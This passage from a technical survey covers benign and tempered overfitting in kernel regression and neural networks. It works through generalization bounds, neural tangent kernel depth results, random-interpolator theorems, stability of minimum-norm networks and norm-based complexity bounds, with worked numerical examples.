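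For the excess error to vanish as n grows, the features must also have a special kind of distribution. Bartlett and colleagues proved that when the distribution stays fixed and the variances fall as k^(−α)·(log k)^(−β), the excess error goes to zero only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Even then, Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that k* is of order n/log n and R of order n·log n, so the excess error due to noise falls only like 1/log n. Halving it requires squaring the sample size, for example from a million to a trillion.

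Benign overfitting is much easier when the number of weak directions grows faster than the sample size n. If a few strong directions come with n² weak ones of small total variance, the excess error is of order (log n)/n, so fitting the noise hardly slows convergence. If there are 100 weak directions per training example, the excess error from fitting the noise stays near 0.01σ² however large n becomes.

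*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) shows that linear classifiers with a bias can still overfit benignly, although they may need more dimensions if there is label noise or the variances are uneven. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other ways of measuring the size of the weights. It also shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian features can lead to very different conclusions, for example when the model minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The formula above assumes Gaussian features, so its numbers may not apply to other data.

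### Kernel regression without regularisation

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum Σaᵢ·K(x, xᵢ), where the kernel K measures how similar x is to each training input xᵢ. Ridgeless kernel regression has no penalty on large weights, so the aᵢ fit every training label exactly. This is again minimum-norm linear regression, with possibly infinitely many features defined by the kernel. The variances λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvalues.

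Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied the Laplace kernel, exp(−c·‖x − x′‖), where a larger c makes the kernel narrower. They proved that if the input dimension d is fixed and odd, the excess error stays above a positive constant as n grows. No choice of c avoids this, even one that depends on the data. (They expect the same for even d.)

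The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately and shows that no single width lets the prediction both follow the regression function f₀ and spike to fit noisy labels. Neighbouring training points are about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the prediction changes too gradually to return from a noisy label to f₀ in the space between points, so it is wrong over a fixed share of the input space. If the kernel is much narrower, the prediction falls towards zero between the points and no longer follows f₀.

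Kernel regression can fit the training labels exactly and still be as accurate as ridge regression if we add to the kernel K a term that equals δ when the two inputs are identical and zero otherwise. This term is zero at a new input, so the prediction there is exactly that of ridge regression with kernel K and penalty δ, while the prediction at a training input equals its label. Mallinar and colleagues make this observation in an appendix.

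In high dimensions, an ordinary kernel already contains a part that acts like this extra term. When d is large, x·x′ is near zero for two random points on a sphere of radius 1, and the Laplace kernel with c = 1 is close to 0.243 + 0.172·(x·x′). For identical inputs, where x·x′ = 1, this line gives 0.415, but the kernel equals 1. The difference of 0.585 acts like a ridge penalty. According to Rakhlin and Zhai, earlier upper bounds for data with d of the same order as n extend to the Laplace kernel.

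Proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks have a similar restriction. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all of them require the input dimension d to be well above the sample size n, and argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A rule whose excess error does not go to zero may still be useful. Mallinar and colleagues therefore distinguish three outcomes, based on how the expected error changes as n grows and the data distribution stays the same.

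| Type | Limit of the excess error in regression | Limit of the error rate with K balanced categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Zero | The lowest possible | Inverse-distance weighting, ridge regression |
| Tempered | Positive and finite | Between the lowest possible and 1 − 1/K | Nearest neighbour, ridgeless Laplace kernel |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing | Ridgeless Gaussian kernel |

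All interpolating rules retain the noise in their training labels, but they differ in how much of it affects new predictions. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) formalises this with information theory. In its example, a memorising rule that takes majority votes at new inputs overfits benignly. The nearest-neighbour rule retains exactly as much noise, but its excess error stays near 0.12.

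For ridgeless kernel regression, the type of overfitting depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If λᵢ = i^(−α) with α > 1, Mallinar and colleagues find that the excess error tends to (α − 1)σ². We can check the case α = 2 by replacing the sums in the formula with integrals. The qᵢ then sum to π/(2√κ), which must equal n, so S = π/(4√κ) = n/2 and the excess error is σ²·(n/2)/(n/2) = σ². Overfitting is benign when the eigenvalues decay more slowly than these power laws, as in the borderline case of Bartlett and colleagues, and catastrophic when they decay faster than any power, as with the Gaussian kernel exp(−c·‖x − x′‖²).

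For the Laplace kernel on a sphere in d-dimensional space, α is d/(d − 1), so the predicted excess is σ²/(d − 1), which more data does not reduce. The predicted excess is 0.11σ² for d = 10 and 0.0004σ² for an image of 2,352 numbers.

These values are approximate, because the features of a real kernel are not independent Gaussian variables. In one dimension, for example, the formula predicts an excess of σ², but the ridgeless Laplace kernel approaches linear interpolation between neighbouring points, whose excess is 2σ²/3. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the excess of the Laplace kernel fell like 1/d, but they could not tell whether the constant was 1.

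The limits can also be irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. On a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions, the Gaussian kernel showed no sign of catastrophic behaviour with up to a million samples.

### Depth and the neural tangent kernel

Kernel results apply to neural networks because a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training. So many weights share the work that each one needs to move only slightly, and over such small moves the output changes in proportion to the weights. The features of this linear model are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, at the random starting values. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) multiplies the derivatives for two inputs and adds up the products:

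K(x, x′) = Σ over weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w)·(∂f(x′)/∂w)

As the width goes to infinity, this sum (suitably scaled) stops depending on the random initialisation. In this limit, if the network's initial output is zero, training the network by gradient descent until it fits the training data exactly gives the same predictions as ridgeless regression with this kernel.

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, worked out how this kernel depends on depth. For inputs of length 1 with u = x·x′, we can calculate the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network layer by layer. Start with g = N = u. For each hidden layer, replace N by N·κ₀(g) + κ₁(g) and then g by κ₁(g), where

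κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π

κ₁(u) = (u·(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π

The kernel is the value of N after the last hidden layer. For two nearly identical inputs, u = 1 − t with t small, so κ₀ is about 1 − 0.45√t and κ₁ is about 1 − t. Each layer therefore passes t on almost unchanged through κ₁ and adds another √t term through κ₀. Adding layers increases the coefficient of √t but never produces a lower power of t.

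The exponent of t in the sharpest term determines how fast the eigenvalues fall. This term is proportional to √t at every finite depth and for the Laplace kernel, so the eigenvalues decay at the same rate in all these cases. In the formula for power laws, the excess error from noise depends only on the decay exponent, so the predicted limit of σ²/(d − 1) is the same for a network with two hidden layers as for one with 50.

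This contrasts with the constructions that reach the minimax rate by storing digits in the weights of a deep network. Bietti and Bach point out that no efficient algorithm is known for learning these deep networks, whereas gradient descent can train networks in the kernel regime, where depth brings almost no benefit.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained on 50,000 images with a tuned ridge penalty, so the experiments compare the kernels but do not test interpolation. With one to four hidden layers, the NTK's accuracy on MNIST was between 98.46% and 98.53%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it fell slightly with depth, from 90.65% to 90.50%.

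This result depends on the activation function. If neurons output 0 or 1 and only the last layer learns, each additional layer halves the exponent of t, so the eigenvalues fall more slowly. By the same power-law formula, the extra error from fitting noise would halve with every layer. But gradient descent cannot train the inner layers of such a network, because the activation function's derivative is zero. Bietti and Bach leave open whether depth helps the kernels of convolutional networks. A later section covers ReLU kernels as depth goes to infinity.

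### Deep networks trained on noisy labels

Mallinar and colleagues also trained ordinary deep networks. In one experiment they sorted CIFAR10 images into animals and vehicles, flipped up to half of the training labels and trained a large convolutional network until it fit them all. Its error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels, and for each share it settled at a positive value as n grew.

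In all their classification experiments, the test error seemed to approach the fraction of training labels that were wrong, so a network trained with 10% wrong labels would get about 10% of new cases wrong. With plenty of data, the nearest-neighbour rule would have about the same error rate, because it copies the label of a very similar training image. Nobody has explained why networks behave this way.

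The networks overfitted in the same way even when the correct label was always +1. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions. When some of the training labels were wrong, networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on up to 360,000 samples, still did not learn to output +1 everywhere.

Stopping the training early gave much better results on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers. When cross-validation chose the stopping time, test error approached zero as n grew, even with many wrong labels, but it did not when the same networks were trained to interpolation. Both sets of networks saw the same labels, so nearly all of the difference must come from the additional training, in which the network memorises the wrong ones. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues could not isolate this effect.

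This increase in error is much larger than the kernel formula suggests for images, where σ²/(d − 1) is close to zero. One possible reason is that images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the relevant d is small. Another is that these networks are not in the kernel regime. Mallinar and colleagues did not separate the effect of dimension from other factors, and their data sets were moderate in size. Their results do not rule out benign overfitting by interpolating networks on some tasks.

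### An exact result for one-dimensional networks

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, avoided the Gaussian assumption by studying a much smaller problem. The input is one number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Among networks that fit the data, they take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, not counting an added linear term. This rule does not correspond to any kernel.

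The resulting function has straight pieces with at most one bend between neighbouring training points. It resembles the rule that joins the points with straight lines, which overfits in a tempered way. But the network uses fewer bends by extending some lines past the training points until they meet, which produces spikes that overshoot the labels.

Whether the overshoot is catastrophic depends on how we measure error. Joshi and colleagues average |f(x) − y|^p over new cases. For p between 1 and 2, the error tends to at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible error, and the constant grows like 1/(2 − p). For p = 2, which is the squared error used throughout the theory of convergence rates, the error goes to infinity.

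A rough calculation explains the threshold at p = 2. If gaps between neighbouring points are measured in units of their average, 1/n, the line joining two neighbours with different labels and a gap of s has a slope of order 1/s. A spike of height 1/s needs a steep line on both sides, so two adjacent gaps must both be smaller than s, which has a probability of about s². The average of height^p is then of the order of the integral of s^(1−p) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2 − p) for p below 2 and infinite for p = 2. With n samples, the smallest relevant s is about n^(−1/2), which suggests that the squared error grows only like log n, roughly doubling between a thousand samples and a million.

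If the training inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, no gap between neighbouring inputs is unusually small, and the overfitting is tempered for every p. With random inputs, the expected error over all possible training sets is infinite even for p = 1, because occasionally the two points nearest an edge of the interval are extremely close together and the line through them continues to that edge. Mallinar and colleagues define their three types by the expected error, so they would call the p = 1 case catastrophic, although the error is moderate on nearly every training set.

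### Networks that learn their features

In the kernel regime, the features stay fixed during training. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed two simple kinds of network that learn their features. In one kind, each neuron outputs the square of a weighted sum of the d inputs. The target is a network of the same kind, whose i-th component has strength proportional to i^(−γ), plus label noise. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

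With a very small penalty, the excess error of these networks first falls and then rises as the sample grows. Let m = n/d be the number of samples per input dimension. Up to constants, the excess error is

m^(−1+1/(2γ)) + (m/d)^(2/5)

as long as m is much smaller than d. The growing term comes from fitting noise. For γ = 1 and d = 10,000, the two terms are equal at m = 60, or 600,000 samples, where each is about 0.13. At m = 1,000 the noise term has risen to 0.40, although the other has dropped to 0.03. The error peaks when m is near d and then falls again, as in double descent. So fitting noise can be harmless at one sample size and harmful at a larger one, for the same network and the same target.

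A well-chosen penalty removes the noise term and gives the best convergence rate any method could achieve on this problem. The derivation uses equations that mathematicians have proved only when m grows in proportion to d. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations hold more widely, and their simulations with d between 100 and 800 match the predictions closely.

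## Is the interpolating network that training finds one of the accurate ones?

A well-chosen penalty prevents the loss of accuracy from fitting noise, but people often train deep networks to a perfect fit without one. Some networks that fit perfectly are useless, such as one made only of spikes, so zero training error cannot by itself explain good predictions. Cao and Gu (2019) raised this objection in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, soon after theorists had proved that gradient descent can bring the training error of very wide deep networks to zero. The training loss may have infinitely many minima, and those proofs did not establish whether gradient descent reaches an accurate one.

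Some theorists have since analysed gradient descent itself. Others have replaced it with a simpler rule that picks either a random network from all those that fit the data or the one with the smallest weights. Several of these results explain less about interpolation than their titles suggest, because they cover networks that don't quite fit the data, or data whose labels contain no noise.

### Gradient descent on very wide networks

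The weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so they stay in a small ball around their random starting values. The capacity of that ball can be small even when the capacity of the whole class is enormous. Cao and Gu used this to bound the error of ReLU classifiers of any fixed depth trained by gradient descent. If the data meet a separation condition, their bound guarantees an error rate of ε with a sample of order ε^(−4) and hidden layers of order ε^(−14) neurons, up to logarithms. The bound therefore falls like n^(−1/4) in the sample size n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% requires 10,000 samples and 100 trillion neurons per layer.

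*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to 1/n. The labels y are +1 or −1, and training minimises the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is small when the output f(x) is large and has the right sign. The paper assumes that the data are separable by the features of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the random start. This means that a small step from that start in one direction in weight space moves the output at every training point towards its label by at least γ per unit of distance, where γ is the margin.

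Under this condition, the expected loss on new data, averaged over the steps of gradient descent, is at most of order

L⁶/(nγ²)

up to logarithms. The number of steps times the step size has to be of order n, and each hidden layer needs at least about n³·L¹⁶·d/γ⁸ neurons. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work shows that the dependence on n and γ is the best possible, apart from logarithms.

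### How the exponential factor in depth disappeared

The proof needs a limit on how much the output can change, at any possible input, when the weights move within the ball. The obvious calculation goes layer by layer. Each layer can magnify a change in the previous layer's output by a constant factor C, so after L layers the limit contains C^L. In 2025, Hossein Taheri and colleagues obtained a bound of order exp(cL)/(nγ²) for deep networks, where c is a constant. It covers only smooth activation functions and requires a width of at least order 1/γ^(6L+4).

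A randomly initialised layer rarely magnifies a given input that much. Li and colleagues show that at any N inputs fixed in advance, the output changes by at most about L² times the distance the weights have moved, provided the width is at least of order L¹⁰·log N times the square of that distance. To extend this to every input, they lay a grid over the input space, spaced finely enough to cancel the factor C^L at inputs between grid points. The number of grid points is exponential in L, but it affects the required width only through its logarithm, which is proportional to L.

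For deep networks, an earlier bound can be stronger than the new one. In 2021, Zixiang Chen and colleagues showed that the error of a wide enough ReLU network is at most of order L^(3/2)/(γ√n). That bound improves more slowly with data than the new one but grows much more slowly with depth. (They also gave a version with a factor of 4^L, which is smaller only for narrower networks.) The table compares the two bounds for a million samples and γ = 1/6, leaving out constants and logarithms.

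| Layers | L^(3/2)/(γ√n) | L⁶/(nγ²) | Sample size above which the newer bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.0023 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.56 | 70 million |
| 10 | 0.19 | 36 | 36 billion |
| 20 | 0.54 | 2,300 | 18 trillion |

Both columns are upper bounds, so the table doesn't show that deeper networks predict worse. The margin γ may also change with depth, which the table doesn't account for.

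The required width is far beyond anything practical. With ten layers, six inputs and γ = 1/6, the newer bound drops to 1 at 36 million samples, where each layer would need about 10^45 neurons. When Li and colleagues compare their work with earlier results, they list a required width of L¹⁶/γ⁸. That width is enough for their guarantee on the training loss, but their guarantee for new data multiplies it by n³d.

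The experiments do not test the dependence on depth, because the networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The label depends on two of the d inputs, and the test error was about 0.15·d²/n, which matches the predicted dependence on n and d. The runs that varied n used d = 6, for which this problem has only 64 possible cases.

The theorem also does not guarantee interpolation. The average training loss is at most of order 1/(nγ²), up to logarithms, and a misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2. The bound therefore allows about 1/γ² misclassified training examples, however large n is.

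If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the margin γ becomes too small for the bound to fall as data are added. Wrongly labelled inputs look like all the others, so a direction of length 1 in weight space can separate them from the rest only through chance patterns, whose strength is of order 1/√n. The margin is therefore at most of order 1/√n, and nγ² stops growing.

### Lazy training with flipped labels

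Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, do allow wrong labels. Lazy training is another name for the kernel regime. Their inputs form two clusters, one for each label, and each label is flipped with probability p. The network takes one step of gradient descent per example, in a single pass through the data. Its error rate on new cases, whose labels are flipped equally often, is at most

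p + exp(−c·(n·α·(1 − 2p)·Δ / S)²)

where α is the step size and c a constant. Δ is the amount by which the neural tangent kernel is larger, on average, for two inputs from the same cluster than for two from different clusters. S is the steepest slope of the trained network as its input changes. No classifier can do better than p, so the second term limits the excess error.

Each training example shifts the network's output at a new input towards its own label, and shifts it more if the two inputs come from the same cluster. Wrong labels shift the output the other way, so the net shift per example is proportional to 1 − 2p, and the average output grows in proportion to n. A function with slope at most S is rarely far from its average over a cluster of this kind, so the output almost always has the right sign once the average is much larger than S.

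Depth enters through S, which can be as large as (2·log(width))^(L−1). With a width of 1,000, that is about 36,000 for L = 5 and 18 billion for L = 10. Even if we ignore the step size and Δ, the sample size n must exceed S before the second term starts to shrink. The theorem needs much wider networks than this, so the real requirement is larger. A trained network may be less steep than this limit allows, but Zhu and colleagues don't establish that.

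A separate proof shows that the network also overfits, because its training loss can become arbitrarily small. The result is benign overfitting only if the same network has both low training loss and low test error, and the bound on test error is for the weights after one pass through the training data.

Zhu and colleagues' regression result is weaker. If the input dimension d grows in proportion to n, the excess error settles at a constant of the order of the noise variance σ². An excess error that stays at this level would count as tempered overfitting, although they describe the result as a verification of benign overfitting.

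### Regression at nearly the minimax rate

Kohler proved that gradient descent on overparameterised deep networks achieves a near-minimax rate for regression with noisy labels when the regression function has any smoothness r of at least 1/2. (A function has smoothness 1/2 if its value changes by at most a multiple of √‖x − z‖ between any two points x and z.) Earlier results of this type, by Kohler with Adam Krzyżak and with Selina Drews, came close to the minimax rate only at r = 1/2.

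The network consists of a large number K of small networks side by side, and its output is a weighted sum of theirs. The activation function is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The training procedure has these steps:

1. Set the weights of the final sum to zero, and draw the other weights at random. The first-layer weights come from a range proportional to log n·n^(1/(2r+d)), and all the rest from a fixed interval.
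2. Take about K³/log n steps of gradient descent with a step size of order 1/(n·K³).
3. Clip the predictions to a range of order log n.

The range of the first-layer weights adapts the network to the target. First-layer weights of order n^(1/(2r+d)) let the small networks vary over distances of about n^(−1/(2r+d)), which is also the averaging radius of the inverse-distance rule. Anyone using the procedure therefore has to know r in advance.

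Depth hardly matters, since each small network has a fixed number of layers, about log₂(r + d) + 1. For d = 10 and r = 8, each has 6 layers of 1,352 neurons. But the theorem requires K to grow faster than n to the power 36.6 million, so nobody could build the full network even for n = 2. With that many random small networks, some combination of them is almost certain to be close to the regression function f₀, and gradient descent only has to find suitable weights for the final sum. Kohler notes that the same rate holds if training changes only those weights and leaves the small networks at their initial values.

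The theorem compares the trained network with an accurate network near the starting weights, and does not state that the trained network interpolates. On noisy data, the accurate network has a training error close to the noise variance. The theorem's only condition on the inputs is that they are bounded, which allows the distributions with repeated inputs on which every near-exact fit has an excess error of at least 1/5. A network that predicts well on those distributions therefore cannot interpolate.

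### Drawing an interpolating network at random

Another approach, motivated by experiments, is to leave out gradient descent and study how accurate a typical interpolating network is. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) cites work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and their colleagues, who found that gradient descent on small batches of data behaves much like a random draw from the networks that fit the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues also found that test accuracy depends little on the optimisation method.

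Yoshida and colleagues assume that labels have no noise and that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the target exactly. Take the target y = 2x and the model (a·b)·x + c·x², with parameters a, b and c. The correct settings have a·b = 2 and c = 0, and they form a curve in three-dimensional parameter space. One training example with non-zero x gives one equation, which leaves a surface of settings that fit. The curve lies on this surface but has no area, so a random point on the surface is almost certainly wrong. A second example with a different non-zero x leaves only the curve, so every setting that fits both examples is correct.

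In general, each example removes one dimension from the set of wrong settings that fit, but the correct settings satisfy every equation. Once the wrong settings have fewer dimensions than the correct ones, a random draw from all the settings that fit has zero error with probability 1. This happens at the latest when n reaches

(number of parameters) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1

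A larger network has more parameters, but it usually also has more parameter settings that compute the correct function. For deep networks without activation functions, which compute linear functions, the threshold is one more than the number of parameters in the smallest network that produces the labels, regardless of the trained network's size.

For networks with activation functions, the threshold grows with width, and the proof requires the trained network to have the same depth as the network that produced the labels. Suppose the network that produced the labels has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output, and the trained network has hidden layers of 1,000. The formula then gives a threshold of 11,122 examples, although the trained network has about a million parameters. The activation function must equal its own power series near every point, as the logistic function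 does, so the theorem excludes ReLU networks.

The zero-error conclusion depends on an exact fit, but no training procedure fits the labels to infinite precision. For weights within a distance ε of an exact fit, Yoshida and colleagues show that the error is very likely at most (qε)², where q bounds how fast the output changes with the weights and can be very large in a deep network. They tested the linear case by drawing random weights for networks of two, four and six layers until the training loss fell below 0.01, repeating this 1,000 times, and found results consistent with the threshold. Random drawing was too slow for a small convolutional network on MNIST, so they trained it with Adam instead.

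A single wrong label breaks the argument, because the correct settings no longer fit the data.

### Counting good and bad ReLU networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, compare volumes rather than dimensions, which lets them handle ReLU networks and some noise. They assume that a small network of width w₀ and depth L₀ approximates the target to within τ/2 everywhere. They then draw the weights of a larger network, of width w and depth L, uniformly from all the settings between −M and M that fit every label to within τ. The error t is the share of new inputs on which the larger network's prediction misses the target by more than τ.

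A fixed network with error at least t fits n independent noise-free examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). Averaged over training sets, the networks that fit the data but have error at least t therefore fill at most a share e^(−tn) of the parameter space.

The good networks include ones that contain a copy of the small network. The copy occupies w₀ neurons in each layer, and the other neurons have biases so negative that their output is always zero. The weights on connections leaving those other neurons can take any value, because they multiply zero, so only about w₀·w of the w² weights in each layer have to stay near particular values. If each of these has to stay within a fraction 1/q of its range, such networks fill at least a share q^(−w₀·w·L) of the parameter space.

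The chance of drawing a bad network is at most the ratio of the two shares, e^(−tn)·q^(w₀·w·L), which is tiny once t is well above w₀·w·L·log q / n. Small changes to the weights of the copy can grow exponentially over its L₀ layers, so the tolerance 1/q has to shrink exponentially with L₀, and log q grows in proportion to L₀. The final bound on the error is of order

w₀·L₀·w·L/n

up to logarithms. Because it grows with w while the number of parameters grows with w², it can be informative for a network with many more parameters than samples.

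If the small network has two layers of 10 neurons and the large one has ten layers of 1,000, only about 100,000 of the large network's roughly 10 million weights have to stay near particular values. With ten inputs, τ = 0.01, and weights and inputs between −1 and 1, log q is at most about 58. The bound then falls below 1 once the number of samples reaches 5.8 million times a constant that grows with the number of inputs. The large network's capacity, WL·log W, is over a billion.

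The bound weakens in proportion to the depth of both networks, because each extra layer of the large one adds w₀·w weights to control. Adding layers can still help when it allows a better approximation. For targets that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can represent using weights of limited total size, Madhow and Wang obtain a squared error of order (w/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)), with the width fixed and the depth growing like (n/w)^(d/(2d+3)). At d = 10 the error has the same exponent as for the convolutional networks with limited weights that Yang and colleagues studied. However, Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers the best fit to noisy data, while Madhow and Wang's covers a random fit to noise-free data.

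### Corrupted labels and the random draw

If somebody has changed m of the n labels, the small network no longer fits the data. The proof by Madhow and Wang adds narrow spikes that correct the m wrong predictions, about m/L of them in each layer, and then counts disguised copies of the enlarged network. The spikes exist only in the proof, and the network drawn at random need not contain any. The bound on the error becomes

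w·(w₀·L + m)·L₀/n

again up to logarithms. If m stays bounded as n grows, the error still goes to zero for a fixed architecture with enough room for the spikes, even though the network reproduces the wrong labels. If m grows, the architecture has to grow too, because the theorem requires a width of at least order w₀ + m/L.

With a constant fraction ε of wrong labels, the result is much weaker, because the bound levels off at about w·ε. For a width of 1,000, the bound is vacuous unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. In the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the error of trained networks approached ε itself, without the factor w. Madhow and Wang compare their result to tempered overfitting but point out that it holds only over a range of sample sizes, since the guaranteed error eventually grows like log n. Their result also uses networks whose depth is proportional to n.

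They describe the random draw as an unrealistic learning rule meant to isolate what the architecture contributes. If the architecture alone makes most interpolating networks accurate, gradient descent needs no bias towards accurate ones and only has to avoid a bias towards inaccurate ones. The volume argument cannot rule out such a harmful bias, because the good networks in the example may fill as little as e^(−5.8 million) of the parameter space, and a training method follows a path through that space instead of sampling it evenly.

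### Stability of minimum-norm networks

A learning method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions. A stable method that interpolates also predicts well on new examples. If we replace one training example with a new one and retrain, the second network fits the new label exactly. By stability, the first network gives nearly the same output at that input, so its prediction is close to the new label even though it was not trained on it. For networks with one hidden layer, *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) uses stability to bound the gap between training and test loss by about 1/n on separable data, where n is the number of training examples.

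For deep networks, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, study the network with the smallest weights among all those that fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly. This is the only one of the main results here that assumes exact interpolation of a fixed training set by a deep ReLU network. It needs three conditions:

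- Some network fits the data with the size of each layer's weight matrix at most B, and B does not grow with n.
- One layer, number k, has a weight matrix close to rank one, which means that it passes on little more than a single number, a weighted sum of its inputs.
- That number is already stable when one training example changes.

The first condition effectively excludes noise, because fitting more random labels takes larger weights. The definition of stability effectively excludes it too, because no method can predict a randomly flipped label in advance.

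Under these conditions, the whole network is stable. A rank-one layer reduces its input to a single number. Because the network has no biases, the later layers can only multiply that number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative, and the training labels fix both constants. The number also can't be close to zero at a training point, because the later layers would then need large weights to bring the output up to 1, and minimising the norm keeps the weights small.

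The guarantee weakens exponentially with depth when B is above 1. If layer k has exactly rank one and the single number changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most about (1 + 8B^(2L−k+1))·ε. With B = 2 and ten layers, the factor multiplying ε is about 33,000 for k = 9 and 4.2 million for k = 2. The factor can be larger if the layer only approximately has rank one, with terms up to order B^(3L). B cannot be below 1, because the inputs have length at most 1 and the outputs have to reach 1, so the factor never shrinks with depth.

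El Harzli and colleagues also give an example in which the network is unstable without the rank-one layer. The training set contains the input (1/2, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1, and the minimum-norm network with three layers computes 2x₁ − 10x₂ for non-negative inputs. If (1/4, 0) replaces (1/2, 0) with the same label, the network computes 4x₁ − 10x₂ instead, and its output at (1/2, 0) rises from 1 to 2. The strongest direction in the middle layer carries only x₂, so that part of the network is perfectly stable.

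However, the example works only for tiny samples. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot return 1 at both (1/4, 0) and (1/2, 0), and no such network can interpolate a sample that contains both points. So the example shows that the proof needs some condition on the layer after the stable part, but not that deep networks become unstable on large data sets.

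El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether trained networks contain a stable part of this kind. It is also uncertain whether training finds the minimum-norm solution they assume. They justify this assumption with results on gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps and infinite training time, but those results guarantee only a solution that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest norm. Such a solution may be a local minimum or a saddle point with larger weights, and the stability theorem does not apply to those.

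## Do bounds based on weight size or compressibility give informative numbers?

A network with small weights can compute only a limited range of functions, however many weights it has, so theorists tried basing bounds on the size of the weights instead of their number. This works well for a linear predictor, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weight vector has Euclidean norm at most M and every input has norm at most B, the Rademacher complexity on n training samples (how closely the class of predictors can match random signs) is at most MB/√n, regardless of the number of weights. For M = 10, B = 1 and n = 50,000, this bound is about 0.045.

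### From 2^L to √L

For a deep network, M becomes a product with one factor per layer. The usual factor is the layer's Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The bounds then have the form

c(L)·B·M₁·M₂·…·M_L / √n

where Mⱼ is the largest Frobenius norm allowed in layer j. Most of the progress has been in the factor c(L).

In 2015, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound in which c(L) is of order 2^L. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced it to √(2·log 2·L) + 1. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, obtained

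15·√(1 + R₁ + … + R_(L−1))

where Rⱼ is the product of the first j layers' spectral norms divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen its input. It equals the Frobenius norm only if the layer has rank one, and otherwise it is smaller. If it is half the Frobenius norm in every layer, the sum under the root stays below 2, and c(L) no longer grows with depth.

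The table gives these bounds for 50,000 samples and inputs of length 1, leaving out the constant in the oldest bound. The spectral norms are half the Frobenius norms.

| Layers | Factor 2^L, all norms 1 | Factor √L, all norms 1 | Sellke's factor, all norms 1 | Factor √L, all norms 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.021 | 0.095 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 5 trillion | 0.042 | 0.095 | 380 |

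Because of the constant 15, Sellke's bound is smaller than the √L bound here only for networks with at least 295 layers.

The 2^L comes from a proof that removes layers one at a time. Let Z be the largest total agreement with the random signs that any network in the class can reach. Removing the last layer multiplies the bound on the average of Z by M_L for the weights and by 2 for the ReLU. Repeating this for all L layers gives the factor 2^L.

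Golowich and colleagues apply the same steps to the average of exp(λZ), where λ is a positive number to choose later. Each step still costs a factor of 2. But the average of Z is at most (1/λ)·log(average of exp(λZ)), and the logarithm turns 2^L into L·log 2. If M is the product of all the norms, the average of Z is then at most

MB√n + λ·M²B²n/2 + (L·log 2)/λ

The best λ makes the last two terms add up to MB√n·√(2·log 2·L), and dividing by n gives the bound.

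They also removed the explicit dependence on depth, but the resulting bound shrinks more slowly with n. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of the spectral norms is not too small, a very deep network must have at least one layer whose two norms are nearly equal. That layer has almost rank one and passes on little more than a single number, so the whole network behaves like a shallow one followed by a simple function of one variable. The bound falls like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so it helps only when the depth L is larger than about √n.

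### The depth that remains in the product

If each of 50 layers has norm 1.2, the product of the norms is about 9,100, which is why the last column of the table reaches 380. Bringing that value down to 1 would take about 7 billion samples, and each additional layer of norm 1.2 multiplies the number of samples needed by 1.44.

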